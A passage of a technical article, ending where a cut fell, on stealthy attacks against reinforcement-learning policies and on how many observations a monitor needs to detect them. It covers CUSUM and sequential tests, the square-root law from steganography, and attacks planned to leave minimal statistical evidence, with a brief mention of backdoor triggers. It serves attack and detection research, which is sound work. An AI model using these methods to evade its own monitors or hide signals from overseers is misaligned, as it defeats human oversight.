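# Stealthy attacks on reinforcement-learning policies and the number of environment interactions they require

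## The attacker, the victim, the monitor, and what counts as an interaction

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The agent learns a policy, which is a rule that maps each observation to an action or to probabilities over actions. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, and such networks have learned to play Atari games and control simulated robots. An attacker can make a competent policy fail at its task by falsifying a sensor reading, replacing a command on its way to a motor, or acting as a difficult opponent.

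The victim is the agent under attack. The monitor is whoever or whatever tests the victim's data for signs of an attack, and it may be the victim itself. An attacker usually has to learn something before it can do harm, and then has to avoid detection while doing it. Both require interactions. An interaction is one step of the environment, consisting of a state or observation, an action, and the resulting reward and next state.

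### A stock controller as a Markov decision process

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function $P(s'|s,a)$ that gives the probability of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $r(s,a)$, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

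In a small example warehouse, a controller reads how many cases are in stock each evening and orders more for the morning. The next day, customers want two, four or six cases, with equal probability. The state is the evening count, the action is the order, and the reward is the profit after storage costs. The controller's policy is to restock to six cases, so if two remain, it orders four. In normal operation, the evening count is therefore 4, 2 or 0, each with probability one third.

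The return is the sum of rewards over time, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$G = \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t r_t$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a profit of 100 ten days ahead adds about 35 to today's return. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return of an agent that starts in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$. The Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ first and follows $\pi$ from then on:

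$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\, V^\pi(s')$$

In the warehouse, $Q(0,6)$ is the value of ordering six cases when the shelves are empty, and $Q(0,2)$ is the value of ordering only two, which is too few to meet demand on two days out of three. The gap between them is the value lost by ordering two cases instead of six. An attacker who wants to do damage looks for states where such a gap is large.

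### Where and when the attacker steps in

*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey, lists five targets: the environment, the observations, the rewards, the actions and the policy. In the warehouse, an attacker could falsify the stock count, alter the order on its way to the supplier, or corrupt the profit figures the controller learns from. A man-in-the-middle attacker controls the whole channel between agent and environment and can do all of these. An attacker could also be a customer who times purchases to confuse the controller.

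Attacks on observations have received the most study. Russo and Proutiere (2019), in *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies*, showed that against a fixed victim the attacker faces a Markov decision process of its own. The attacker sees the true state $s$ and picks a false state $\bar{s}$. The victim then acts on $\bar{s}$, while the real system moves on from $s$:

$$\bar{P}(s'|s,\bar{s}) = \sum_a \pi(a|\bar{s})\, P(s'|s,a)$$

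If the attacker sets its reward to the negative of the victim's, the best attack is the optimal policy for this new process. So anything that reduces the data reinforcement learning needs may also reduce the data an attack needs.

An attack on actions works in much the same way. In *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel* (Russo and Proutiere, 2021), the attacker sits between the policy and the system and replaces the victim's action with another. The victim sees only the replacement's effect on the next state.

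An attacker who is another player in a shared environment has no access to the victim's inputs or outputs. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) studied this case in *Adversarial Policies*, using simulated contests between humanoid robots. In one game, the victim had to run past a blocker controlled by the attacker. The blocker never stood up, yet it won 86% of episodes, compared with 47% for a normal opponent, because the victim's network responded badly to observations of the blocker's body positions. When the researchers hid the blocker's position, the victim won 99% of the time.

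All of these attacks can target a trained policy whose parameters are fixed. Gleave and colleagues justify assuming a fixed policy by arguing that engineers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it. An attacker with access during training can influence what the victim learns. In *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026), the attacker controls the simulator in which the victim trains and alters transitions but not rewards. The attacker in *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) has less power. It can add visual triggers to a small fraction of a robot's training data, but cannot alter the reward function or the other sensors. Its goal is a policy that behaves normally until the trigger appears.

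### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows the victim's policy and parameters and, in Russo and Proutiere's usage, the dynamics of the system. It can then compute the best attack by standard planning methods, without any interactions. A black-box attacker builds its attack from inputs and outputs alone. *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy* (2023) lists what such an attacker lacks: the victim's training settings, its training rewards and value function, and the architecture, parameters and activations of the deployed network.

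That list leaves out access to the environment, where the term "black-box" covers very different situations. Gleave and colleagues allow their attacker unlimited play against the victim. The black-box attacker in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has no information about the target policy, so it builds its false inputs on a substitute policy. These inputs also fool the target, though less well than in the white-box case. An attacker with a free simulator needs little more than computing time to make up for not knowing the victim, but this may be impractical for one who would need access to a real warehouse or power plant.

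*Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Inkawhich, Chen and Li, 2019) also removed the attacker's access to the environment. The attacker can only eavesdrop while it learns, although it can still alter the victim's inputs once the attack begins. It sees states alone, states and rewards, states and actions, or all three, and trains a stand-in model on whatever it can record. With states alone, for instance, the model learns to predict the next frame of a video game. When actions are visible too, it learns to imitate the victim. Attacks built on the imitator did about as much damage as attacks built on a policy trained in the victim's own environment. The attacker could therefore learn without interacting with the environment, though it needed a long recording of the victim at work.

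### Three counts of interactions

Papers often report a single number of steps, which can refer to any of three kinds of interaction. Learning interactions are those the attacker observes or takes part in to build its attack. Exposed interactions are those in which the attacker can leave evidence for a monitor, either while probing or while attacking. Clean interactions are those the defender used to learn what normal data look like.

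Suppose an attacker of the warehouse knows only that 4 is an ordinary reading, and reports 4 every evening. The controller then orders two cases a day while customers want four on average, so the shelves soon run down and the warehouse loses half its sales. This attack required only one learning interaction, but it is easy to detect, because five readings of 4 in a row have a probability of 1 in 243 in normal operation. A monitor that sounds the alarm at the fifth consecutive 4 catches the attacker within five days of the first false report, and would raise a false alarm only about once a year.

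A more patient attacker first records the true counts to learn how often each occurs. It needs about ninety evenings to estimate each frequency with a standard error of five percentage points. If it only listens, none of these evenings is exposed. It then ignores the true stock and reports 4, 2 or 0 at random in the usual proportions. A monitor that receives only counts and orders then has almost no evidence of the attack, and none if the proportions are exactly right. The orders no longer depend on what is on the shelves, so the warehouse runs short in some weeks and pays to store a surplus in others. The harm is slower and less certain than with the crude attack.

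An attacker who cannot listen has to probe, for example by sending false counts to see what the controller orders. Each probe is then both a learning interaction and an exposed one. Whether learning interactions are exposed depends on where the learning takes place. Gleave and colleagues trained their attackers for 20 million steps, against 680 to 1,360 million for the victims. None of those 20 million steps would be exposed if the attacker trained against a private copy of the victim, but all of them could be if it trained against the deployed victim. In that case, needing less than 3% as many steps as the victim would do little to keep the attacker hidden.

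An attack can also require few learning interactions because the attacker already has knowledge from another source. In *Illusory Attacks*, Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022) trained their victims for one million steps and their learned attacks for four million. Their best-hidden attacks needed no training, but the attacker had to have the environment's transition function, which someone had to measure or write down first.

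The defender also has limited data. If a monitor has recorded thirty clean evenings at the warehouse without a count of 3, the defender can conclude with 95% confidence only that 3s normally occur on fewer than about one evening in ten. An attacker can avoid detection by causing behavior that this sample doesn't rule out as normal.

### Three meanings of "stealthy"

In most of the literature, a stealthy attack is one that changes each observation or action only a little. The idea came from image classification, where researchers had found that changes too small for a person to see could make a network mislabel a picture. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, applied it to policies at test time, in what they described as the first study of its kind. They attacked policies for four Atari games and limited the change in each pixel's brightness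 to $\epsilon$, on a scale from 0 to 1. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, a change too small to survive conversion to an 8-bit image, the score fell by half or more in many cases. Later work mostly kept the size limit. *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (2025) points out a practical drawback, which is that the attacker needs real-time access to the agent.

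Other researchers count attacked steps. In *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the attacker may falsify at most $N$ observations per episode, and a second neural network chooses when. That network has to train over many episodes, so attacking fewer steps requires extra interactions for training.

A third group calls an attack stealthy if the data the monitor receives are statistically close to normal data. Researchers measure this closeness with the KL divergence, which is zero when no test can tell the two apart.

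Small changes do not guarantee statistical closeness. If the true count in the warehouse is 2 and the attacker reports 3, the change is as small as possible. But the count is never 3 in normal operation, so a monitor with knowledge of the process can establish from this one reading that something is wrong. Limiting the number of attacked steps would not help, since one step was enough. The patient attacker, by contrast, may report 4 when the shelves are empty or 0 when they are full. These changes are as large as the range of readings allows, yet the stream of counts looks the same as in normal operation.

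In their paper on action attacks, Russo and Proutiere point out that a limit on size ignores the dynamics of the process, and that the attacker may not know what the victim compares its data with. In a stock-control problem of their own, an attack with a limit on statistical evidence took roughly three times as long to detect as one with a limit on distance, at a similar loss of performance.

Franzmeyer and colleagues found a wider gap when they attacked victims in four simulated control tasks, with observations scaled by their largest absolute value. Their monitor was a detector trained on clean interactions, with its threshold set to give a false alarm in about 3% of unattacked episodes. It flagged conventional attacks with a small budget, 0.05 per step, in 76% to 100% of episodes. One of these attacks lowered the victim's score on a cart-pole balancing task only from 500 to 485, and the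 detector still caught it in 87% of episodes. Their "perfect illusory" attacks, which had a budget twenty times as large, show the victim a false starting state and then a made-up sequence that follows from it by the environment's ordinary rules. The detector flagged about 3% of these episodes, no more than its false-alarm rate, even though the victim's score on the cart-pole task fell to 30.

Statistical closeness always depends on which data are compared. If the warehouse monitor also has the till receipts, it can check each evening's count against the last count, the order and the sales. The patient attacker's random reports will then contradict the receipts on at least two evenings in three. In Russo and Proutiere's model of action attacks, the victim computes its reward from the state and the action it intended, so the reward does not reveal the attack, but a separate measurement of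 the action's effect might. The robots of Gleave and colleagues falsify nothing, so a monitor that checks the victim's sensors for tampering would find none. However, the activations inside the victim's network differ clearly from those that a normal opponent produces, and a monitor with access to them could test for this difference.

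## How many observations it takes to detect an attack

A monitor must decide from the data whether the system is running normally (hypothesis $H_0$) or an attacker is interfering ($H_1$). The mathematics is simplest when the distribution of the data under each hypothesis is known exactly.

Suppose a controller predicts each sensor reading and records the prediction error. In normal operation, the errors are independent and Gaussian, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. An attacker adds a constant $d$ to every reading, which shifts the mean error to $d$ and leaves the variance unchanged. If $d = 0.1$, the shift is a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, too small to detect from a single reading.

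### Evidence as a log-likelihood ratio

The log-likelihood ratio measures how strongly one error $x$ favors an attack over normal operation. With $f_0$ as the density of the errors in normal operation and $f_1$ as their density under attack, it is

$$\ell(x) = \ln \frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)} = d\,x - \frac{d^2}{2}$$

The log ratios use the natural logarithm, so they are measured in nats. With $d = 0.1$, an error of +1 adds 0.095 nats in favor of an attack, and an error of −1 subtracts 0.105. The log ratios of independent readings add up.

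After a fixed number of readings, the monitor can raise the alarm if the sum exceeds a threshold. This is the Neyman-Pearson test, and no other test with the same probability of a false alarm is less likely to miss the attack. With a 5% chance of each error, the monitor needs about 1,080 readings to detect the shift of 0.1.

The KL divergence is the average of the log-likelihood ratio over data from the attacked system:

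$$D(f_1 \| f_0) = \mathbb{E}_{f_1}[\ell(x)] = \frac{d^2}{2}$$

So the attacker gives away 0.005 nats per step on average. In normal operation the sum falls by the same amount per step.

In general, the divergence depends on which distribution comes first. Russo and Proutiere average over attacked data, as here, while Franzmeyer and colleagues average over normal data. The two orders give the same value in the Gaussian example but can differ widely when an attack produces readings that never occur in normal operation.

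Waiting for a fixed number of readings is wasteful because the data are sometimes clear much earlier. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald proposed checking the sum after every reading and stopping as soon as it leaves an interval. For error rates of 5%, the limits are about −2.94 and +2.94 nats. The monitor needs about 530 readings on average, half as many as before. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, recount the proof that, if the observations are independent, Wald's test has the lowest average sample size under both hypotheses at once among all tests with the same error rates.

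A real attacker's shift is rarely constant. In *Learning-based attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Rangi, Khojasteh and Franceschetti (2020) studied a man-in-the-middle attacker who feeds a controller invented readings, computed from an estimate of how the plant behaves. The controller knows the plant exactly, so each invented reading differs from the controller's prediction by some error beyond the usual noise. This error corresponds to $d$. The total evidence is the expected sum of squared errors divided by twice the noise variance, as in the Gaussian formula but with a different shift at each step. For small error probabilities of order $\epsilon$, the time to a decision is about $\ln(1/\epsilon)$ divided by the average evidence per step. They proved that no detection method can do better to leading order, and that a version of Wald's test reaches this limit against one of the attacks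 they consider.

### When the attack can start at any time

Wald's test assumes that the data are either all normal or all attacked. A monitor that has been running for 10,000 quiet steps would have a sum of about −50 nats, and the shift of 0.1 would need another 10,000 steps just to bring it back to zero. In 1954 E. S. Page solved this problem with the cumulative sum rule, or CUSUM, which never lets the sum fall below zero:

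$$c_k = \max\bigl(0,\; c_{k-1} + \ell(x_k)\bigr)$$

The monitor raises the alarm when $c_k$ reaches a threshold $h$.

In the crude attack on the warehouse, the attacker reports a stock of 4 every evening. A 4 has probability 1/3 in normal operation and probability 1 under this attack, so each one adds $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$ nats to the sum. Any other count is impossible under the attack and resets the sum to zero. CUSUM therefore counts consecutive 4s, and a threshold of 5.4 nats triggers an alarm at the fifth in a row.

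The threshold sets both the false-alarm rate and the delay. In normal operation, the probability that the evidence for an attack ever climbs from zero to $h$ is at most $e^{-h}$. False alarms therefore become exponentially rarer as $h$ rises, and a monitor that wants an average of $T$ steps between them needs a threshold of roughly $\ln T$. Under attack the sum climbs by the information rate $I$ at each step, on average. The detection delay is therefore about

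$$\frac{\ln T}{I}$$

Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that no rule can beat this delay in the limit of large $T$, where delay means the average delay in the worst case over starting times and earlier data. CUSUM achieves it in that limit. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) also cites George Moustakides's stronger result that, for independent data, CUSUM with the right threshold has the shortest worst-case delay for any given $T$.

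In the Gaussian example with $T$ equal to one million steps, $\ln T$ is 13.8, so the formula gives a delay of 13.8/0.005, or about 2,760 steps. Making false alarms a thousand times rarer would increase the delay by only half, while halving the shift would quadruple it. The delay is very short when each observation carries a lot of evidence. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies the bound to detecting when a language model starts to make things up. It estimates 3.5 nats of evidence per token (a word or part of a word), which gives a bound of 1.3 tokens for one false alarm per hundred.

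Successive states of a Markov decision process depend on each other, so the formula needs a more general justification. Tze Leung Lai provided one in 1998, on the condition that the average log-likelihood ratio per step settles at a fixed number $I$ after the attack begins. Russo and Proutiere use this result for attacks on actions, in processes that keep returning to all their states. Their information rate is

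$$I = \mathbb{E}_{s,a}\bigl[\,D\bigl(P^{\phi}(\cdot|s,a)\,\|\,P(\cdot|s,a)\bigr)\bigr]$$

Here $P$ is the distribution of the next state without an attack, $P^{\phi}$ is the distribution under the attack $\phi$, and the average runs over the states and intended actions that occur under attack. The victim's action probabilities cancel out of the likelihood ratio, so all the evidence comes from how the system responds. An attacker can choose its replacement actions to keep $I$ below a limit.

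An attack that grows stronger over time may not fit Lai's framework. *Modeling and Quickest Detection of a Rapidly Approaching Object* (2023) notes that the framework requires likelihood ratios that don't depend on when the change began, and that it isn't clear whether the results hold otherwise.

Some operators care more about the chance of any false alarm during a mission than about the average time between false alarms. *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (2025) gives a lower bound on detection latency for this case. The bound replaces the KL divergence with a larger quantity, the logarithm of the average likelihood ratio under attack, which equals $d^2$ in the Gaussian example. For a mission of one million steps, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of missing the detection deadline, the bound's leading terms give a latency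 of at least 1,670 steps.

### How accurate the delay formula is for weak attacks

The figure of 2,760 steps is too high for the Gaussian example. The formula describes what happens when $T$ grows and the attack stays the same, and one million is not large enough for a shift this small. Ramtin and colleagues proved that some older approximations become exact as the shift shrinks and $T$ grows. For a Gaussian shift with $D = d^2/2$, they lead to

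$$T \approx \frac{e^h - h - 1}{D}, \qquad \text{delay} \approx \frac{h - 1 + e^{-h}}{D}$$

When the evidence is weak, the sum moves slowly in both directions, so false alarms are rarer than the simple argument implies. The monitor can therefore lower its threshold from 13.8 to 8.5 nats, which gives a detection delay of about 1,500 steps.

The gap widens for weaker attacks. With one false alarm per million steps, the two formulas give:

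| Shift $d$ | Nats per step | Delay by $\ln(T)/I$ | Delay by the finer formula | Summed shift before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 2,760 | 1,500 | 150 |
| 0.01 | 0.00005 | 276,000 | 60,500 | 605 |
| 0.001 | 0.0000005 | 27.6 million | 564,000 | 564 |

The simple formula cannot be right in the last row, because the monitor raises an alarm about once per million steps even without an attack. The finer formula gives an alarm after 564,000 steps, so the attack shortens the wait by less than half.

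Ramtin and colleagues call an attacker covert if the detection delay grows in proportion to $T$ rather than to its logarithm. To be covert, the attacker has to know the monitor's false-alarm setting and choose the shift to match, which in the Gaussian example means that $d$ must shrink like $1/\sqrt{T}$. If the harm is proportional to the summed shift, an intermediate shift does more harm than the smallest possible one. With $T$ at one million, the sum peaks at about 770, for a shift near 0.0033. If the monitor allows a hundred times as many steps between false alarms, the peak is only ten times higher.

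### The square-root rule

The same square root appears when the attacker wants to avoid detection over a fixed number of steps. Evidence adds up, so $n$ steps with a shift of $d$ give away $n d^2/2$ nats. If the attacker wants to keep the total below 0.1 nats, the shift can be at most

$$d = \sqrt{\frac{0.2}{n}}$$

The shift per step, $d$, is 0.014 over 1,000 steps and 0.0014 over 100,000. The summed shift is $nd = \sqrt{0.2\,n}$, so making the attack a hundred times longer raises it only from 14 to 141. Spreading the shift out still gives the attacker a larger total, since an attacker who used the whole 0.1 nats on one reading could shift it by only 0.45.

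For the best possible test on those $n$ readings, the probabilities of a false alarm and of a missed attack add up to $1 - V$, where $V$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. Pinsker's inequality states that $V \le \sqrt{D/2}$, where $D$ is the total divergence. When $D$ is 0.1 nats, $V$ is at most 0.22, so a monitor with a 5% chance of a false alarm has at most a 27% chance of detecting the attack. This limit applies to every test on those readings, including CUSUM. In the Gaussian case, the exact maximum is about 12%.

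The allowance covers everything the attacker does, so each additional attack uses more of it. After ten such attacks the total is one nat, and the best test at the same false-alarm rate detects the attacker 41% of the time. *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection* (2015) makes the same point about hidden radio messages, where a sender cannot keep reusing a code because each repetition makes detection more likely.

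Researchers first found the rule in steganography, which is hiding a message inside an innocent-looking file such as a photograph. Ker (2010), in *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*, dates the conjecture to 2005 and the first proof to 2006. In the simplest version of his theorem, the file consists of $n$ independent random bits. Hiding a message of size $m$ affects each bit independently with probability $m/n$, and an affected bit has a different probability of being 1 than an untouched bit. If $m$ grows faster than $\sqrt{n}$, an arbitrarily accurate detector exists once the file is large enough, but if $m$ grows more slowly, every detector becomes arbitrarily inaccurate as $n$ grows.

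This version is closer to an attacker who falsifies only a few steps, at moments the monitor cannot predict. Suppose a monitor watches fair coin flips, and the attacker forces some of them to be heads. The attacker can force about 14 heads in 1,000 flips and 141 in 100,000 while keeping the evidence below 0.1 nats, the same figures as for the summed Gaussian shift.

*The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (Filler, Ker and Fridrich, 2009) extended the theorem to files in which each element depends on the one before. This matters for reinforcement learning, where successive states are also dependent. In experiments, *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (Ker, Pevný and colleagues, 2008) tested four detection methods on various message and file sizes, and the results closely followed a square-root law.

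*Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) proved a similar law for radio. A sender can reliably transmit a number of bits proportional to $\sqrt{n}$ in $n$ uses of a channel while a warden listening for the transmission can detect it only slightly better than by guessing. The theorem assumes Gaussian noise on the channels to both the receiver and the warden, a long enough secret shared by sender and receiver, and a known lower limit on the warden's noise. If the number of bits grows faster than $\sqrt{n}$, either the warden can detect the transmission by measuring only signal power, or the receiver cannot decode it reliably.

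Bash and colleagues trace both laws to KL divergence being locally quadratic, so halving a small change in a distribution's parameter cuts the evidence to a quarter. But the parameter that changes can be the variance of the readings rather than the size of the attacker's shift. One of their constructions sends $+a$ or $-a$ at random, in a pattern the warden doesn't know. The readings still average zero, but their variance rises by $a^2$, so the evidence is about $a^4/4$ per step for noise of variance 1.

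An attacker who flips the sign of its shift at random could therefore use shifts of 0.14, ten times the limit for a constant shift, over 1,000 steps for the same 0.1 nats. These shifts largely cancel out in the long run, so they are useless for slowly draining a tank, but they help the attacker a great deal if the harm comes from shaking the system. The sum of the squared shifts still follows the square-root rule, while the sum of their absolute sizes grows like $n^{3/4}$.

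### When the rule does not hold

The rule fails in the attacker's favor if the divergence is zero. Franzmeyer and colleagues give an example with two starting states, which occur with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3. The attacker always misreports the rarer state and misreports the more common one half the time. The victim then sees each state exactly as often as it would without the attack, so it cannot detect the attack from any number of observations. The attack lowers the victim's expected return from 1 to 1/6, while an attacker who always misreports the state lowers it to 0. The harm from such an attack is proportional to how many times the attacker repeats it.

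Steganographers call this perfect hiding, and the amount that can be hidden also grows linearly with the amount of data. It requires exact knowledge of what normal data look like, or unlimited access to samples. Filler, Ker and Fridrich think it unlikely that anyone will achieve this for digital media. An attacker has a better chance in a small environment, such as a warehouse with three possible readings. *Low Probability of Detection Communication* (2019) reports that linear hiding is also possible in certain timing channels, where packet arrival times encode the message, if the sender and receiver share enough secret key.

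The rule also assumes that the monitor knows the distribution of normal data. If the monitor instead estimates the mean error from 10,000 clean readings, the estimate has a standard error of 0.01, which watching the attacked system for longer does not reduce. A constant shift of 0.0045 then stays below 0.1 nats however long the attack lasts. Over a million steps, the shifts add up to about 4,500, ten times the square-root rule's limit for a monitor that knows the distribution exactly.

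If the clean record grows as fast as the attack, the square root law applies again, with a larger constant. *The Square Root Law in Stegosystems with Imperfect Information* (Ker, 2010) gives a parallel to the original law for detectors with imperfect knowledge of normal files.

Not knowing which attack to expect is a separate problem. A CUSUM monitor tuned to a shift of 0.1, with one false alarm per million steps, takes about 280,000 steps to detect a shift of 0.01, compared with 60,500 if it were tuned to 0.01. *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (2009) recommends tuning the rule to the pair of normal and attacked distributions that is hardest to tell apart, among all those the designer considers possible. This limits the extra delay from not knowing the true distributions, but the guarantee doesn't cover attacks outside that set. Monitors that learn what is normal from data have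 both problems.

The rule does not hold when the monitor sees an event that cannot happen in normal operation, such as a count of 3 in the warehouse. The event's normal probability $f_0$ is zero, so the log-likelihood ratio is infinite and one observation is enough to detect the attack. Russo and Proutiere exclude attacks of this kind by requiring that every next state possible under attack is also possible without it.

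Limiting the divergence in the order that Franzmeyer and colleagues use makes impossible readings, those that could not occur without an attack, rare but does not rule them out. If an attacker sends one impossible reading in 1% of episodes and does nothing else, the divergence is about 0.01 nats per episode in their order and infinite in the reverse order. The monitor would catch the attacker in that 1% of episodes and have almost no evidence in the rest.

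When the monitor's observations contain no noise, normal operation never departs from the prediction. Bash and colleagues note that hidden communication is impossible if the warden's channel is noiseless. Similarly, in a control task with deterministic rules, an attacker can avoid detection only by exploiting whatever is still random, which is often just the starting state. Perfect illusory attacks falsify that state.

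## Attacks designed to leave little statistical evidence

An attacker who knows how the best monitor works can plan the attack to limit the evidence it leaves. Russo and Proutiere limited the information rate for an attacker who replaces the victim's actions. For an attacker who falsifies observations, Franzmeyer and colleagues limited the KL divergence of everything the victim sees and does in an episode. An attack that leaves no evidence does no lasting harm if the monitor can see the true state, but it can do a great deal of harm if the attacker controls what the monitor sees.

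### Replacing the victim's actions

In the action attack, the attacker sees the true state $s$ and the victim's intended action $a$, and sends the system another action, $\bar{a}$. It therefore faces a decision process whose state is the pair $(s,a)$:

$$\bar{P}(s',a'|s,a,\bar{a}) = P(s'|s,\bar{a})\,\pi(a'|s')$$

The replacement action determines how the system moves, and the victim's policy then determines the next intended action. If the attacker wants to do as much damage as possible, its reward is $-r(s,a)$.

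Russo and Proutiere argue that detection matters because a robust policy may not exist. They prove that the victim's loss is at most a constant times the largest total variation distance between the next-state distributions of any two actions. Because this bound doesn't depend on the victim's policy, they suggest that the loss depends mostly on the environment. The argument is weak, since some policies could still lose much less than the bound allows. The bound is also loose. With a discount factor of 0.95 and rewards between −1 and 1, the constant is 760, while no policy can lose more than 40.

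Their main contribution is a limit on the information rate, $I \le \varepsilon$. The warehouse example shows what this limit allows. The controller restocks to six cases, so the evening count is normally 4, 2 or 0 with equal probability. Suppose the attacker can cut any order by two cases. If it cuts every order, the count is 2 one time in three and 0 two times in three, and the warehouse loses sales of two-thirds of a case per day on average. A monitor then gains $\tfrac{2}{3}\ln 2$, or 0.46 nats, of information per evening.

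If the attacker instead tosses a coin each morning and cuts the order only on heads, the probabilities of 4, 2 and 0 become 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. This halves the daily harm but reduces the daily evidence by four-fifths, to 0.087 nats. With one false alarm per thousand evenings, the simple delay formula gives about 15 evenings until the alarm for the constant attack and 79 for the random one. By then, the warehouse has lost sales of about 10 cases under the constant attack and 26 under the random one. The attacker cannot increase orders in the same way, because restocking to eight cases would leave six on a day of low demand, a count that never occurs in normal operation.

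The exact information rate is awkward to work with because it depends on how the attacker mixes its replacement actions. Russo and Proutiere use an upper bound that prices each replacement separately:

$$\bar{I} = \mathbb{E}_{s,a,\bar{a}}\bigl[\,D\bigl(P(\cdot|s,\bar{a})\,\|\,P(\cdot|s,a)\bigr)\bigr] \;\ge\; I$$

The attacker can calculate in advance how much evidence each replacement adds. In the warehouse, for example, every cut order adds 0.46 nats. The only unknowns are the frequencies $\xi(s,a,\bar{a})$ with which each combination of state, intended action and replacement occurs. The damage and the evidence are both weighted sums of these frequencies, and the conditions that make the frequencies consistent with the environment and the victim's policy are also linear. The problem is therefore a linear program, which standard software solves quickly for small environments. To carry out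 the attack, the attacker chooses among the replacements for each state and intended action in proportion to their frequencies in the solution.

The bound makes the attacker more cautious than necessary. For cutting half the orders, the bound is 0.23 nats, but the exact rate is only 0.087. An attacker limited to 0.23 nats could cut 78% of the orders by using the exact rate. Russo and Proutiere describe the optimization problem that uses the exact rate as hard to solve. For long-run average rewards, it may be easier than they suggest, because the exact rate is a convex function of the frequencies and general convex solvers can handle a limit on such a function.

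The best attack is usually random. A deterministic attack does a fixed amount of damage and leaves a fixed amount of evidence, and the best one within the evidence limit tends to fall short of that limit. The attacker can use up the remainder by randomly mixing in a more harmful attack. In the warehouse example, randomness has a further benefit that the upper bound does not account for. Random replacement blends the distribution of the next state with the normal one, so the evidence falls faster than the damage.

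An attacker who does not know the environment can use reinforcement learning instead of the linear program, provided the algorithm can learn a randomized policy. The attacker can either impose the limit directly or subtract a penalty from its reward at each step, proportional to that step's log-likelihood ratio. If the attacker does not know this ratio, Russo and Proutiere suggest that it learn the ratio and the attack together, updating the attack more slowly.

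A defender can reverse the program to find the least evidence that any attack must leave to push the victim's average reward below some level $\rho$. The defender can use this minimum to compare policies before deployment. In this model, the minimum is always above zero if $\rho$ is below the average reward without an attack. This is because the monitor sees the true states and intended actions, and the reward depends only on these. If their long-run distribution is the same as without an attack, the average reward must be the same too.

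In some environments, the reward depends on the action actually carried out. If a monitor observes these rewards, the information rate has an extra term, the KL divergence between the attacked and normal reward distributions. If the reward is deterministic, a single wrong value exposes the attack.

### The stock-control experiment

Russo and Proutiere tested their method on a stock-control problem with room for 35 items and random daily demand averaging six items. They tuned three attacks to reduce the victim's reward by similar amounts. The first could change each order by at most three items. The second was the random attack from the linear program, with an allowance of 0.21 nats per step. The third was a deterministic attack trained with a penalty for leaving statistical evidence. They started each attack after 25 steps, when stock levels had settled, and averaged the results over 100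 simulations.

One monitor ran CUSUM with exact knowledge of the attack, while another estimated the attacked transition probabilities from recent data, using 38 windows of different lengths. The random attack was the hardest to detect, and detection took roughly three times as long as for the distance-limited attack. The comparison favored the distance-limited attack, because the researchers had restricted its replacement actions to keep its information rate finite.

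The deterministic attack produced about 0.56 nats of evidence per step when the weight on evidence was below about 12, and none when the weight was higher. No setting gave it an intermediate rate like that of the random attack.

A detection delay three times as long is still fairly short. By the simple formula, a monitor that allowed only one false alarm per million steps would detect an attack using the full 0.21 nats after about 66 steps. The experiment therefore shows how much an attacker can gain by planning around the evidence, but at a level of damage that a good monitor would still notice fairly soon.

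### Shaking a linear system

The same trade-off has an exact solution for linear systems with Gaussian noise, which engineers use to model many physical processes. The system's state $x$ is a list of numbers that the controller tries to keep near zero. The attacker adds its own input to the controller's and minimizes

$$\text{evidence per step} \;-\; \beta \times \text{average squared size of } x$$

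The weight $\beta$ is the number of nats that the attacker is willing to give away for each unit of damage.

A one-dimensional case shows why randomness helps the attacker. Suppose the controller brings the state back to zero at every step, apart from noise of variance 1. A push of size 1 in a known direction adds 1 to the average squared state and produces 0.5 nats of evidence. A random Gaussian push with variance 1 increases the average squared state by the same amount but produces only $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-\ln 2)$, or about 0.15 nats. At $\beta = 0.25$, the best deterministic attack is to do nothing, while the best random attack doubles the average squared state.

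Russo and Proutiere proved that the best Gaussian attack always beats the best deterministic one. It has the same average perturbation as the deterministic attack, with added random noise.

There is also a limit $\beta^*$ above which no best attack exists. In the one-dimensional case, a push of size $y$ adds $y^2/2$ nats of information and $y^2$ to the damage. If $\beta$ is above 1/2, a larger push is always better for the attacker, so it pushes without limit and the attack is no longer stealthy. In a two-dimensional example from Russo and Proutiere, the limit is about 0.373, a value that applies only to that system and its noise. Their controller normally brings the state back almost at once. As $\beta$ approached the limit, the attacked system took longer to settle and came close to instability, and the information rate rose.

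*Process Resilience under Optimal Data Injection Attacks* (2025) studies a related trade-off for falsified measurements in industrial process control. The attacker keeps the measurements statistically close to normal while pushing the plant's states, and the controller's estimates of them, as far from normal as possible. The paper measures both distances with the KL divergence, so it counts any departure from normal operation as damage, even if it does the operator no harm.

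### Falsifying a whole episode

An attacker who falsifies observations has more freedom, because the monitor no longer sees the true state. Franzmeyer and colleagues call an attack $\epsilon$-illusory if it solves

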